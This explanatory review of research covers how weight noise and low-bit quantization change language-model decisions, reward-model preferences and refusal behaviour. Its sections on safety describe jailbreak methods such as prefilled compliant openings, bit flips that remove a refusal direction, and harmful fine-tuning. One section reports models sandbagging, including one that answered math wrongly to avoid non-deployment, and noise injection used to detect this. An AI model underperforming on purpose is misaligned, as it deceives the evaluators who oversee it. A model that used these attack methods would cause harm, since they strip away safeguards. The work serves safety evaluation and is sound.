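Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but showed that they don't require changing the weights. They left the model intact and made each "copy" by adding a random number to each token's final score. A copy kept its numbers for every question, so one might always slightly favor "so" over "then". As before, they selected the best copies and took a vote among their answers. The table gives results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

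| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 63.3% |
| Noise on the weights, best 50 of 1,000 copies | 74.7% |
| Vote over random samples from the original model | 77.7% |
| Noise on the weights, best 50 of 5,000 copies | 80.7% |
| Noise on the scores, best 50 of 1,000 copies | 81.3% |

Noise on the scores was more efficient here, but weight noise nearly matched it with five times as many copies. When both methods used 5,000 copies, Dufour and colleagues found no significant difference in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each method did better in three of the other six. In strong models, much of the gain comes from voting alone, because it favors answers that the model reaches in several ways. Weaker models also benefit from selection, which removes copies that are usually wrong.

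Some noisy copies of a model that seemed to be experts at a task had gained no useful skill. On a chemistry task with ten possible labels, adding noise to Qwen2.5-1.5B's weights and selecting among the resulting copies raised accuracy to 24.9%. But the selected copies gave the most common label 76% of the time, and always giving that label would have scored 31.9%.

Dufour and colleagues argue that weight noise works mainly by shifting the token scores. They estimated these shifts from the gradients alone, without running the noisy model. The estimates predicted 89.7% of the changed tokens at σ = 0.001, but only 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. Gan and Isola counted experts at 0.005, where this simple account probably misses much of what the noise does, although the two groups used different models. Dufour and colleagues tested no model with more than 7 billion weights, and they don't rule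 out real specialists nearby.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer a third explanation, that the original model already has the specialist abilities and needs only a constant shift to use them. They trained one list of numbers per layer and added it to the activations for every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, as much as a standard method with far more trainable numbers. Random noise could sometimes produce a similar shift by chance. The explanation also fits the result of Dufour and colleagues, since a fixed bias on the token scores is a constant shift applied at the very end.

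### Copies that differ behind a stable average

Under all three explanations, noisy copies of a model behave differently from one another, even when their average score barely moves. If noise adds four points to half the copies' math scores and takes four from the other half, the average change is zero even though every copy's score changed. Averaging over tasks can hide just as much, because a copy may gain on math what it loses on chemistry. Gan and Isola make a related point about training, where a low, flat overall loss can hide steep rises and falls on individual tasks.

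Variation between noisy copies of a network matters most when the noise is permanent. An analog chip keeps roughly the same programming errors for every user, so its owner has one particular copy rather than the average one. In the image classifier that Jacobson and colleagues trained without noise, adding noise of 0.03 at test time produced copies with an average accuracy of 72.0% and a standard deviation of about three points between draws. Training with noise of the same strength reduced the standard deviation to about half a point. Noise-aware training can make copies more alike in overall accuracy, but two chips with the same score may still make mistakes on different inputs.

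## What rounding weights to fewer bits does to decisions

Whether rounding changes a decision depends on the size of the errors and on how close the decision was to begin with.

### The size of a rounding error

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, is the integer rounding described earlier, often with one scale factor for each group of 32 or 128 weights. If the largest weight in a 4-bit group is 0.07, the permitted values are 0.01 apart, so a weight of 0.0234 becomes 0.02.

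Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step. If the step is s and all errors between −s/2 and s/2 are equally likely, the average squared error is s²/12 and the standard deviation is s/√12. A step of 0.01 gives a typical error of about 0.003. Random noise of that strength is enough to lower Qwen2.5-7B's coding score. At 8 bits, the same group of weights would have a step of 0.00055 and a typical error of 0.00016.

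One large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If a weight of 0.7 joined the group above, the step would grow to 0.1, and every weight smaller than 0.05 in magnitude would round to zero. Smaller groups limit this problem but need more scales. Storing one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights, for example, adds half a bit per weight.

Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, measured how the number of weights sharing a scale affects the decisions of Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses among named options. Rounding the weights to 4 bits changed 76% of Laya's decisions when each table of weights had a single scale, 9.6% with one scale per channel, and 5.5% with one per 32 weights.

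### Choosing roundings with sample data

Round-to-nearest ignores the activations, although an error in a weight does more harm when that weight multiplies a large activation. Two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, run sample text through the model to measure the activations. GPTQ chooses rounded weights Ŵ that make ‖(W − Ŵ)X‖ small, where W holds the original weights and X the sample activations. This reduces the error in the layer's output, even if some weights end up further from their original values than round-to-nearest would leave them.

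AWQ multiplies the weights in the most important channels by a factor before rounding and divides the matching activations by the same factor when the model runs (tianpan.co, 2026). If the factor is 2, the rounding error on each of these weights stays about the same size but multiplies an activation half as large.

A smaller output error does not guarantee fewer changed decisions. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) compared rounding methods on reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. For a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ's typical output error in the layers they checked was a third of that from round-to-nearest. Yet GPTQ changed 9.2% of the model's preferences, while round-to-nearest changed 7.0%. GPTQ rounds weights without information about which decisions are close.

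### The margin model

Suppose a model prefers one option to another by a margin m, and rounding adds an error to that margin. The options could be two answers to a question, or a refusal and a compliant reply. If the error follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the decision changes with probability

Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Here σ measures the noise on the margin, not on the weights. An exact tie changes half the time. The probability falls to 16% when the margin equals σ, 2.3% when it is 2σ, and 0.1% when it is 3σ.

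Churn, the share of decisions that change, is the average of these probabilities, so it depends mostly on how many decisions have small margins. If small margins are evenly spread, with a share ρ of decisions per unit of margin, churn is about 0.4ρσ. For example, if 10% of decisions have a margin below 1 and σ is 0.5, about 2% of decisions change.

Halving the rounding noise halves churn, the share of decisions that change, but cuts the average rise in loss to a quarter. As rounding gets finer, the rise in perplexity therefore shrinks much faster than churn, which is one reason a rounded model can have almost the same perplexity as the original and still make many different decisions.

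Close decisions behave as the formula predicts. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) reports tests on the diffusion language models LLaDA and Dream, with both weights and activations rounded to 4 bits. Among token choices with a margin below 0.1, 47% changed in LLaDA and 51% in Dream.

The share of decisions that change when a model's weights are rounded can vary greatly with the questions. Rounding Laya's weights to 4 bits changed 4.3% of its decisions on questions like those in its training data, but 21.4% on 800 questions from public tests. Khan and Tiwari found that only 4% of the questions in the first group had a margin below 1, compared with 59% of the public ones.

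### Quantized reward models

Developers also use reward models to choose the best of several answers from a language model. This can mean scoring dozens of answers per question, so they often quantize the reward model to save money. Shewale and colleagues tested eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one answer is better. A model is right about a pair if it gives the better answer the higher score. Rounding the weights to 4 bits changed which answer the model preferred in 1.1% to 12.3% of pairs, depending on the model and the rounding method.

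Rounding can change many of a model's decisions while barely changing its accuracy. Shewale and colleagues rounded the Llama-3.2-1B reward model with NF4, a 4-bit format whose permitted values lie closer together near zero, where most weights are. Its accuracy fell from 88.41% to 88.38%, a net loss of one pair. But its preference changed on 119 pairs (4.0%), 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right.

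The table gives the results for the six models from one family, Skywork-Reward-V2.

| Base model | Original accuracy | Churn, NF4 | Accuracy change, NF4 (points) | Churn, round-to-nearest | Accuracy change, round-to-nearest (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 87.5% | 6.8% | −2.1 | 12.3% | −5.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 88.4% | 4.0% | −0.03 | 7.0% | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.1% | 3.6% | −1.0 | 6.2% | −3.3 |
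| Llama-3.2-3B | 93.2% | 2.4% | −0.9 | 3.0% | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94.9% | 1.2% | −0.4 | 2.3% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.1% | 1.2% | −0.2 | 1.6% | −0.7 |

The nearly equal losses and gains in Llama-3.2-1B are unusual. Accuracy fell in every row, and the smallest model with round-to-nearest lost 258 correct preferences while gaining only 110. Someone tracking accuracy would have noticed a problem there, but not that one preference in eight had changed.

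Larger test sets show the same cancellation in other kinds of model. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, gave 31,275 public questions to a 4-bit build of Clef, a 27-billion-parameter model that picks one option from a fixed list. It got only six fewer right than the original, but 436 answers changed from right to wrong, about 430 from wrong to right, and more than 100 from one wrong option to another. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) reports that an image classifier with 6-bit weights lost 0.29 points of accuracy and had 5.3% churn, rising to 24.5% among low-margin images.

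### Why churn falls with size

Larger reward models have less noise relative to their margins. Shewale and colleagues divided σ by the standard deviation of each model's margins, because the models' scores are on different scales. With NF4, this ratio fell from 0.34 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.10 in the largest, and the share of decisions with a margin below 2σ fell from 24.9% to 7.0%. Nearly all the decisions that change are in that range, so a larger model has fewer decisions that rounding is likely to change.

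The trend does not always hold. Blagojevich and Sunderland compared Clef with its 9-billion-parameter version on 2,400 questions. With one 4-bit format, churn fell from 5.8% in the smaller model to 3.5% in the larger, but with NVFP4 it fell only from 5.8% to 5.7%. Their NVFP4 builds rounded the activations as well as the weights, which may explain part of the difference.

### Where the formula fails

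The formula identifies which decisions are at risk better than it predicts how many will change. In all 30 combinations of reward model and rounding method, at least 89% of the changes were in decisions with a margin below 2σ. But when Shewale and colleagues measured σ on half the RewardBench pairs and predicted churn on the other half, the formula overestimated churn every time. For the smallest model with NF4, they predicted 11.8% and observed 7.5%. For the largest, they predicted 2.1% and observed 1.2%.

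The diffusion models fit the curve much better, with an average gap of 0.1 percentage points for LLaDA and 0.8 for Dream. But in that test the researchers chose σ to match the observed changes, so the fit supports the curve's shape but doesn't show that it can predict churn from measured noise.

The formula can also underestimate churn. Shewale and colleagues tested three generative judges, which are ordinary language models that read two answers and write "A" or "B" for the better one. The margin is the difference between the scores of those two tokens. With round-to-nearest, the formula predicted 23.6% churn for Qwen2.5-3B, but 37.6% of its decisions changed. Some decisions changed even when the margin was three to five times σ, which would almost never happen if the noise were normally distributed.

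One possible reason is that σ varies between inputs. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The two methods in a pair usually made large errors on the same texts, with an average correlation of 0.82. If rounding disturbs some inputs much more than others, a single σ will overstate the noise on most inputs and understate it on a few, which could produce both kinds of failure. Because the methods' errors are correlated, switching to another rounding method may leave many of the same inputs affected.

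If the goal is only to know a build's churn, measuring it directly works better than using the formula. Churn measured on a sample of 200 RewardBench pairs predicted churn on the rest with an average error of 1.0 point, compared with 2.4 points for the formula. The formula did better when Shewale and colleagues used an estimate from one set of questions to predict churn on a very different set, because it accounts for the new margins. A simple curve fitted to the margins did about as well as the formula, so the useful information is in the margins and not in the assumption that the noise is normally distributed.

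### Picking the best of 64 answers

Rounding is more likely to change a reward model's choice when the model picks one answer from many, because the top few scores are often close. Shewale and colleagues gave the original and NF4 versions of the Llama-3.2-1B model the same 64 candidate answers to each of 1,000 math problems. The two versions picked different candidates on 50.3% of the problems, even though their RewardBench accuracy differed by only 0.03 points.

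Some of these switches are weak evidence about the effect of rounding because they involve ties. The original model's scores are in BF16, which is coarse enough that several candidates can tie for first place, and an arbitrary rule then picks one. Excluding switches that involved a tie, the two versions disagreed on 34.5% of the problems.

Also, in most switches the two candidates reached the same final answer in different words. The final answer differed on only 4.5% of the problems. The original version's accuracy was 0.8 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance.

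Shewale and colleagues repeated the test with five other combinations of model and method. Across all six, the chosen candidate changed on 14.6% to 65.7% of the problems, without counting ties, and the final answer changed on 2.6% to 9.6%. The loss in RewardBench accuracy poorly predicted which combinations would change most. A different 2-billion-parameter reward model lost 0.84 points of accuracy with round-to-nearest, 28 times as much as the Llama model with NF4, but its chosen candidate changed on only 22.1% of the problems.

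All of these were math problems, where different solutions often reach the same correct answer. On an open-ended request, two candidates with different wording may differ in content too, so switching from one to the other could matter more. The experiments tested only the choice between finished answers, so they don't show what happens to a language model trained on a quantized reward model's scores.

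### Do margins shrink or shift?

The margin model assumes that rounding is as likely to raise a margin as to lower it. Khan and Tiwari describe a different account, which Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama proposed in August 2026. It holds that rounding turns a margin m into roughly c·m + b, where c is usually below 1, so margins shrink toward zero. Blagojevich and Sunderland report that the fitted shrinkage predicted churn in 16 language models with a median error of 1.0 point.

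Shrinkage alone cannot change a decision. If c is 0.62 and b is zero, a margin of 2 becomes 1.24 and the same option wins. But shrinkage makes the decision easier for noise to reverse. Noise has a 16% chance of reversing a decision with a margin of σ, and a 27% chance if the margin first shrinks to 0.62σ.

There is evidence that rounding shrinks margins somewhat. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites earlier work in which 4-bit GPTQ lowered models' confidence in the right answer, especially where they were already unsure. *HiFA4* (2026), which studied 4-bit attention calculations rather than 4-bit weights, found narrower margins even on questions that both the original and rounded versions answered correctly.

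How much margins shrink seems to depend on the model and the rounding method. On a set of hard math comparisons, round-to-nearest shrank the margins of the smallest Qwen3 reward model by about 41%, but those of the largest by only 3%. NF4 shrank the smallest model's margins by 9% and slightly widened the largest's. Shewale and colleagues then added shrinkage and a constant shift to the margin model and tested it on new comparisons. The extended model beat the simpler one in 17 of 30 cases, little better than chance.

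Khan and Tiwari instead found a shift when they rounded Laya's weights. The value of c stayed between 0.95 and 1.01, while b fell from −0.02 at 8 bits to −0.43 at 4 bits and −1.23 at 3 bits. Close and clear decisions therefore lost about the same amount of margin on average. Their fitted line predicted churn to within 1.3 points at each precision.

Part of that shift may come from how they measured the margin. They compared the original winner with the best other option after rounding. When there are several other options, the best is often one that the noise raised, so even balanced noise lowers this margin on average.

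Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, avoided this effect by comparing the same two tokens before and after compression. Among close decisions, the typical compressed model lowered the margin 50.4% of the time. This result is compatible with shrinkage, because taking 10% off a margin of 0.1 moves it by only 0.01, far less than the noise. It is inconsistent with a large constant shift, at least in the language models Felicio tested. Balanced noise therefore describes close decisions well, and shrinkage matters mainly for decisions with moderate margins.

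### From changed probabilities to changed decisions

Developers who publish a quantized model often report how far its token probabilities have moved from the original's. Felicio studied what can be inferred about a model's decisions from this measurement, using 802 altered copies of 19 models. The nine kinds of alteration included rounding weights, adding noise, and deleting weights or layers.

Total variation is the share of probability that moves from some tokens to others, or ½ Σ|p − q|, where p and q are a token's probabilities before and after rounding. Suppose three tokens start at 50%, 40% and 10% and end at 44%, 47% and 9%. The total variation is 7%, and the most likely token has changed. The top token can change only if the total variation is at least half its original lead, which in this example is half of ten points, or 5%.

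Averaged over a text, total variation was almost equal to churn. The median ratio of churn to total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. If 3% of the probability moves on average, about 3% of the token choices change. This match is not a mathematical necessity, since the half-the-lead rule would allow several times more changes. Felicio found that balanced random noise on the token scores gives nearly the same ratio, which further supports the margin model.

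KL divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), is the more common measure but is harder to interpret. A small disturbance of size ε changes margins in proportion to ε but raises KL divergence in proportion to ε². Churn is therefore proportional to the square root of KL divergence, so a build with a quarter of the divergence still has half the churn.

The conversion also depends on the text. If every token has a KL divergence of 0.04, the average square root is 0.2. If a quarter of the tokens have 0.16 and the rest have none, the average divergence is still 0.04, but the average square root is 0.1, which implies about half as many changed decisions. Math solutions resemble the second case because most of their tokens are nearly certain. When Felicio compared pairs of copies across different models and texts, the copy with the lower KL divergence had more churn in 11% of pairs, while the copy with the lower total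 variation had more churn in 1%.

Churn and total variation are not always nearly equal. Their ratio fell to 0.91 for one model on computer code. In Laya, rounding gave a ratio of 0.92 on familiar questions but 1.83 on the public tests, where far more decisions were close.

### Is churn damage?

Rounding can change a model's decisions without making them worse. If a model scores two answers almost equally, switching from one to the other does little harm. Laya's accuracy, for instance, was close to chance on the public tests where its churn was highest. Felicio compared two methods that delete weights in Gemma-3-4B instead of rounding them. Both changed nearly the same share of token choices on school math problems, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

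Some decisions also change when the weights stay the same. Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted the same build, switched serving software and changed the number of requests in a batch. These changes altered between 0% and 0.92% of decisions. Rounding to 8 bits altered 0.9–2.1%, so the low end of that range falls within this ordinary variation. Rounding to 4 bits altered 3.5–5.8%, which is clearly above it.

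The objection holds up well when a reward model chooses among ordinary answers. Shewale and colleagues had four small reward models pick from 16 candidate answers to each of 2,319 math problems, before and after rounding the models' weights with NF4. Across all four models, rounding changed a right pick to a wrong one 104 times and a wrong pick to a right one 80 times, a difference that could be due to chance.

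Balanced noise can still reduce accuracy when most of the close decisions were originally right. In the smallest reward model with round-to-nearest, 82% of the decisions with a margin below 2σ were originally right. Rounding changed 31% of the wrong decisions in this group and 16% of the right ones, but there were so many more right ones that 332 became wrong and only 137 became right.

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) describes a similar effect in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. The 4-bit agents hallucinated 1.3 to 2 times as often as the originals, both early and late in a task. Almost none of these failures were new. When the right choice is only slightly more likely than the next option, that option is usually a mistake the original model already makes occasionally, so rounding makes those mistakes more frequent.

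### Persuasive wrong answers

The clearest harm appeared when Shewale and colleagues had reward models rank solutions to 1,260 math problems, each with one correct solution and three wrong ones that another language model had written to be persuasive. The smallest model ranked a wrong solution first on 5.9% of the problems before round-to-nearest quantization and on 10.5% after. Across the four models below 8 billion parameters, rounding changed 146 choices from right to wrong and 54 from wrong to right. It had no clear effect on the 8-billion-parameter model.

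GPTQ did much less damage to the smallest model, which was fooled on 7.0% of the problems. NF4 made the Skywork models easier to fool, with 73 choices becoming wrong and 35 becoming right. It made a second family of reward models harder to fool, with 13 choices becoming wrong and 41 becoming right. Among generative judges, the same rounding made Qwen2.5-7B easier to fool and Mistral-7B harder. Results from one model therefore don't show whether 4-bit rounding will make another easier to exploit.

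Shewale and colleagues expected stronger attacks to do more harm, so they had a larger model write the wrong solutions and kept only the three most attractive ones for each problem. But the effect of rounding disappeared, because the original model often chose these wrong solutions too, by a margin too wide for rounding to change the choice. Rounding did the most harm when the wrong answers were persuasive enough that the original model only narrowly preferred the right one.

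## Whether refusal and values fail before ability does

Small changes to a model's weights can weaken refusal while leaving its abilities almost intact. They can also strengthen refusal, or leave it unchanged while ability declines. Which happens depends on the model, the exact errors in its weights, and partly on how testers score the replies.

### Why refusal might be fragile

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that whether a chat model refuses depends largely on the first few tokens of its reply. Kaya (2026) shows this effect in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*. Kaya sent 562 harmful requests to three small chat models and wrote the first tokens of a compliant reply for them. The table gives the share of requests for which each model then produced harmful content.

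| Model | No tokens written | 2 tokens | 8 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.6% | 10.9% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.4% | 29.0% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.4% | 3.2% | 10.5% |

Two tokens increased harmful replies four- to eightfold. A weight error that changes only the opening of a reply could have a similar effect.

Andy Arditi and colleagues report that refusal also depends largely on one direction in the residual stream. A direction is a list of numbers, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its number and adding up the products gives the projection, which tends to be higher when the model is about to refuse. Removing the direction makes the model comply with harmful requests.

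A single direction is a convenient target for an attacker, and 25 or fewer chosen bit flips can remove refusal from some models. But relying on one direction does not obviously make refusal fragile to random errors. The projection onto that direction adds up thousands of activations, so independent errors should mostly cancel. Rounding also leaves the direction almost unchanged. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared the refusal directions of original and quantized models and found a cosine similarity above 0.97 in every case, where 1 means that two directions are identical.

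### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, introduced the term "safety basin" for the region around a chat model's weights in which it keeps refusing. They moved each model along a random direction and tested it at regular steps:

tested weights = θ + αd

Here θ is the original weights and d is random noise, scaled so that its overall size in each layer matches that of the weights. At α = 0.25, the added noise is a quarter as large as the weights. Peng and colleagues tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights (LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna) on 80 plainly harmful requests. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list of typical refusal phrases.

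All four models kept refusing while the size of the weight perturbation, α, was small. At slightly larger α, refusal dropped almost abruptly. Ability appeared to decline more gradually, and Peng and colleagues concluded that the basin shape, a flat region with a sudden drop at its edge, was unique to safety.

The evidence for that contrast is thin. The ability curves come from LLaMA2 alone, with its weights moved along one random direction, and cover only three subjects (algebra, US history and US foreign policy). The foreign policy score was slightly higher at α = 0.15 than in the original model. Chen and colleagues have since found basins for math, coding and general knowledge, so a flat region followed by a collapse is not unique to refusal. Part of the difference may come from the choice of questions. If a model refuses all 80 requests by a wide margin, its refusal rate can't change until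 the noise is large enough to overcome that margin. Weak noise can change scores on a hard knowledge test because the model's preference between answers is often slight.

In the sample replies that Peng and colleagues printed, whether refusal or ability failed first depended on which direction the weights were moved from the original model. At α = −0.25, LLaMA2 solved an easy budget problem correctly but gave instructions for spreading viruses. At α = +0.25, it refused the virus request but replied that the budget problem was missing information.

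At α = ±0.5 the model wrote gibberish, which a keyword list would count as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrases. This error affects only the outer edge of the basin, since perplexity stayed low until α passed about 0.4 in either direction. A classifier that judged whether each reply was unsafe gave a similar basin.

The basin's shape depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, as well as on the weights. Peng and colleagues scored the basin's average depth on a scale where 100 means that every noisy copy refuses everything. Removing the system prompt cut an older Mistral model's score from 74 to 21. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion version.

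Weak noise even improved safety against some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal. Four of six jailbreaks worked on the original LLaMA2, but some slightly noisy copies resisted them much better. Attackers had tuned many of these prompts to the exact weights, so a small change could stop them from working. Peng and colleagues point out that an attacker could respond by tuning prompts against several noisy copies at once.

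### Directions that lead out of the basin

A very small change to the weights can take a model out of its basin if it is in the wrong direction. After Peng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2 on ten harmful examples, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.2% to 85.2%. The distances Chen and colleagues measured show that this kind of fine-tuning moves the weights far less than random noise that a model easily withstands.

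In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtracted the weights of a base model, which has no safety training, from those of its chat version and called the result the alignment direction. The chat model stayed safe over a wide range when they moved its weights along this direction, but quickly became unsafe when they moved them along directions produced by harmful fine-tuning. They renamed the safe region a "narrow safety basin".

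Their further claim that movement at right angles to the alignment direction is dangerous in general is too broad. In a space with billions of dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to any given one, and Peng and colleagues found that models tolerate a good deal of movement in random directions. Yang and colleagues measured cosine similarities with the alignment direction of about 0.0006 for harmful fine-tuning and 0.008 for random noise. Both are close to zero, so the angle to the alignment direction doesn't explain why harmful fine-tuning does so much more damage than random noise.

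Their training method penalizes weight changes at right angles to the alignment direction. When they fine-tuned LLaMA2 on data containing up to 20% harmful examples, the method reduced harmful replies from an average of 21.5% to 4.1% with no loss of accuracy on the task. The penalty covers nearly every direction, so it may help partly by keeping the weights close to where they started.

### Noise that exposes underperformance

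A model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reasoned that weight noise might disrupt the tendency to underperform before it damaged the underlying ability. A sandbagging model's score would then rise with noise, while an honest model's score would rarely rise much.

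They added noise at 100 strengths up to σ = 0.01, repeated this five times, and divided the best noisy copy's score by the score without noise. Some models had instructions to answer wrongly. Others had been fine-tuned to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Mistral Large had no instruction to underperform, but it was given a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. The table gives some of these ratios.

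| Model and test | Reason for underperforming | Ratio when honest | Ratio when underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | Instruction | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-7B, school math | Missing password | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, school math | Developer's note | 1.08 | 1.52 |

Guessing could account for part of the highest ratio. A score can't exceed 100%, so Phi-3-medium must have started below 10%, less than the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Noise that stopped it from deliberately choosing wrong answers would have raised its score at least two and a half times, even if the noise had also erased all its knowledge of science. The math results are stronger evidence because a guess is very unlikely to give the right number.

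Mistral Large solved two-thirds of 30 math problems after reading the note, and in some replies said it was answering wrongly to stay under the threshold. Two noisy copies solved all 30 and did not mention the note. This is the most realistic of the cases, although 30 problems is a small test.

Tice and colleagues found noise that removed dispositions and spared abilities, but they took the best of about 500 noisy copies each time, so their results don't show that noise usually does this. Most of these dispositions also came from a prompt or a narrow round of fine-tuning, and may be shallower than a chat model's trained refusal.

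### Builds that keep their quality and lose refusal

Kadadekar looked for the same pattern in quantized models that people use. The study covers 51 combinations of model and build, from six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The builds came from AWQ, GPTQ and llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. In nine combinations, quality fell by no more than 2 points, or rose, while refusal of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points.

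| Model | Build | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ, 4-bit | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ, 4-bit | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | llama.cpp, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
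| Mistral-7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | llama.cpp, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

This table includes seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds but only two of the 34 quantized llama.cpp builds. A company that tested safety only if quality had dropped would have approved all nine.

The results are weaker evidence about whether the models' abilities survived. "Quality" here is BERTScore, which measures how closely an answer resembles a reference answer. Llama-3.2-1B's score rose by 8 points after rounding to 4 bits, probably because its answers changed in a way that BERTScore happens to score higher, rather than because the model became more capable.

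The size of the losses also depends on how the replies are scored. When a language model was used as the judge, the largest change in refusal was 57 points instead of 68. With this scoring, no 3-bit llama.cpp build changed by more than 8.2 points, so the Llama-3.2-1B case at 3 bits would not have qualified. The largest losses are still far too big to be explained by a difference in scoring.

Builds that lost more refusals also tended to begin their replies in more varied ways (correlation −0.78). This fits the idea that refusal depends on a few standard opening words. Kadadekar found no such link between lost refusals and changes in the refusal direction. Neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless requests had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was true in both safe and dangerous builds.

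Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, found the opposite order of failure in a larger model. Qwen3.6-27B refused 98% of directly harmful requests at every precision tested, from 16 bits per weight down to an average of 1.1, while its score on a general knowledge test fell from 95.2% to 87.7% at the lowest precision. The 1.1-bit build belongs to a line of models designed for very few bits, so it may have had extra training. But a more ordinary build averaging 2.8 bits also kept both its refusals and its abilities.

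### Opposite shifts in two small models

Kaya tested whether ordinary 4-bit rounding changes refusal in a consistent direction, and chose the main tests before collecting the data. The tests used the three models in the opening table, with weights rounded to the nearest permitted value in groups of 64. In one test, Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of the 562 harmful requests. In the other, each model received 400 jailbreak prompts and began its own replies. A language-model judge decided whether each reply did what the request asked. The table gives the change in compliance, in percentage points, from the 16-bit original to the 4-bit build.

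| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, compliant start written for the model | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Jailbreak prompts, model begins its own reply | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only two of the changes are statistically significant. The share of requests on which Qwen2.5-3B continued a harmful reply rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, and the share of jailbreak prompts that Llama-3.2-3B followed fell from 45.0% to 34.8%.

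Llama's 4-bit build also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5%, but refused ordinary harmless requests about as often as before. Rounding seems to have made it more likely to refuse that style, rather than better at recognizing harm. The shift disappeared when Kaya began the replies to the jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is", so it depends on how Llama opens its reply.

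At 8 bits, no model's overall rate shifted significantly, but the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of the harmful requests, in both directions. At 4 bits, it changed on 8% to 18.5%. Sampling replies from the original Llama twice changed 18.9% of the verdicts, so a single changed refusal is very weak evidence that rounding had an effect.

Loss of ability does not explain the shifts. Kaya used perplexity to measure how well each build predicted the original model's replies to harmless prompts. Rounding to 4 bits raised perplexity by about 4% for Llama and about 15% for Qwen2.5-3B, yet Llama's refusal shifted more. An MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B had about 30% higher perplexity than the original but was no more likely to continue a harmful reply. Kaya did not test skills such as math or coding, so these results don't show whether those skills changed.

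### Random, mirrored and half-size errors

A 4-bit build adds one particular error, E, to the original weights W. Kaya tested whether the shifts came from that exact error or would follow from any error of the same size. Kaya made six copies of each affected model with random errors as large as E, three by shuffling E within each group of weights and three by drawing noise from a normal distribution.

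The random errors sometimes raised compliance and sometimes lowered it. In Qwen2.5-3B, the changes ranged from −2.5 to +2.7 points and averaged +0.4. In Llama, they ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points and averaged −1.1. Neither average is distinguishable from zero, so neither model consistently becomes more or less compliant when its weights change.

Kaya then multiplied the real error E by a number a to change its sign or size, giving the weights W + aE. Setting a = 1 reproduces the 4-bit build's weights, and a = −1 reverses the sign of the error. The table shows the rise in loss and the change in compliance.

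| Error added | Qwen2.5-3B, loss | Qwen2.5-3B, compliance | Llama-3.2-3B, loss | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 × E | +0.131 | −3.0 | +0.061 | +3.7 |
| ½ × E | +0.033 | +2.7 | +0.005 | −5.8 |
| 1 × E (4-bit build) | +0.144 | +6.2 | +0.038 | −10.3 |
| 2 × E | +0.855 | +10.7 | +0.224 | −17.8 |

Mirroring the error tended to reverse the shift in compliance. Neither reversal is statistically significant on its own, but each mirrored copy clearly differs from the real build. Halving the error roughly halved the shift. In Llama, the halved error lowered compliance by 5.8 points but raised perplexity by only 0.5%, an increase that an ordinary quality check would probably miss.

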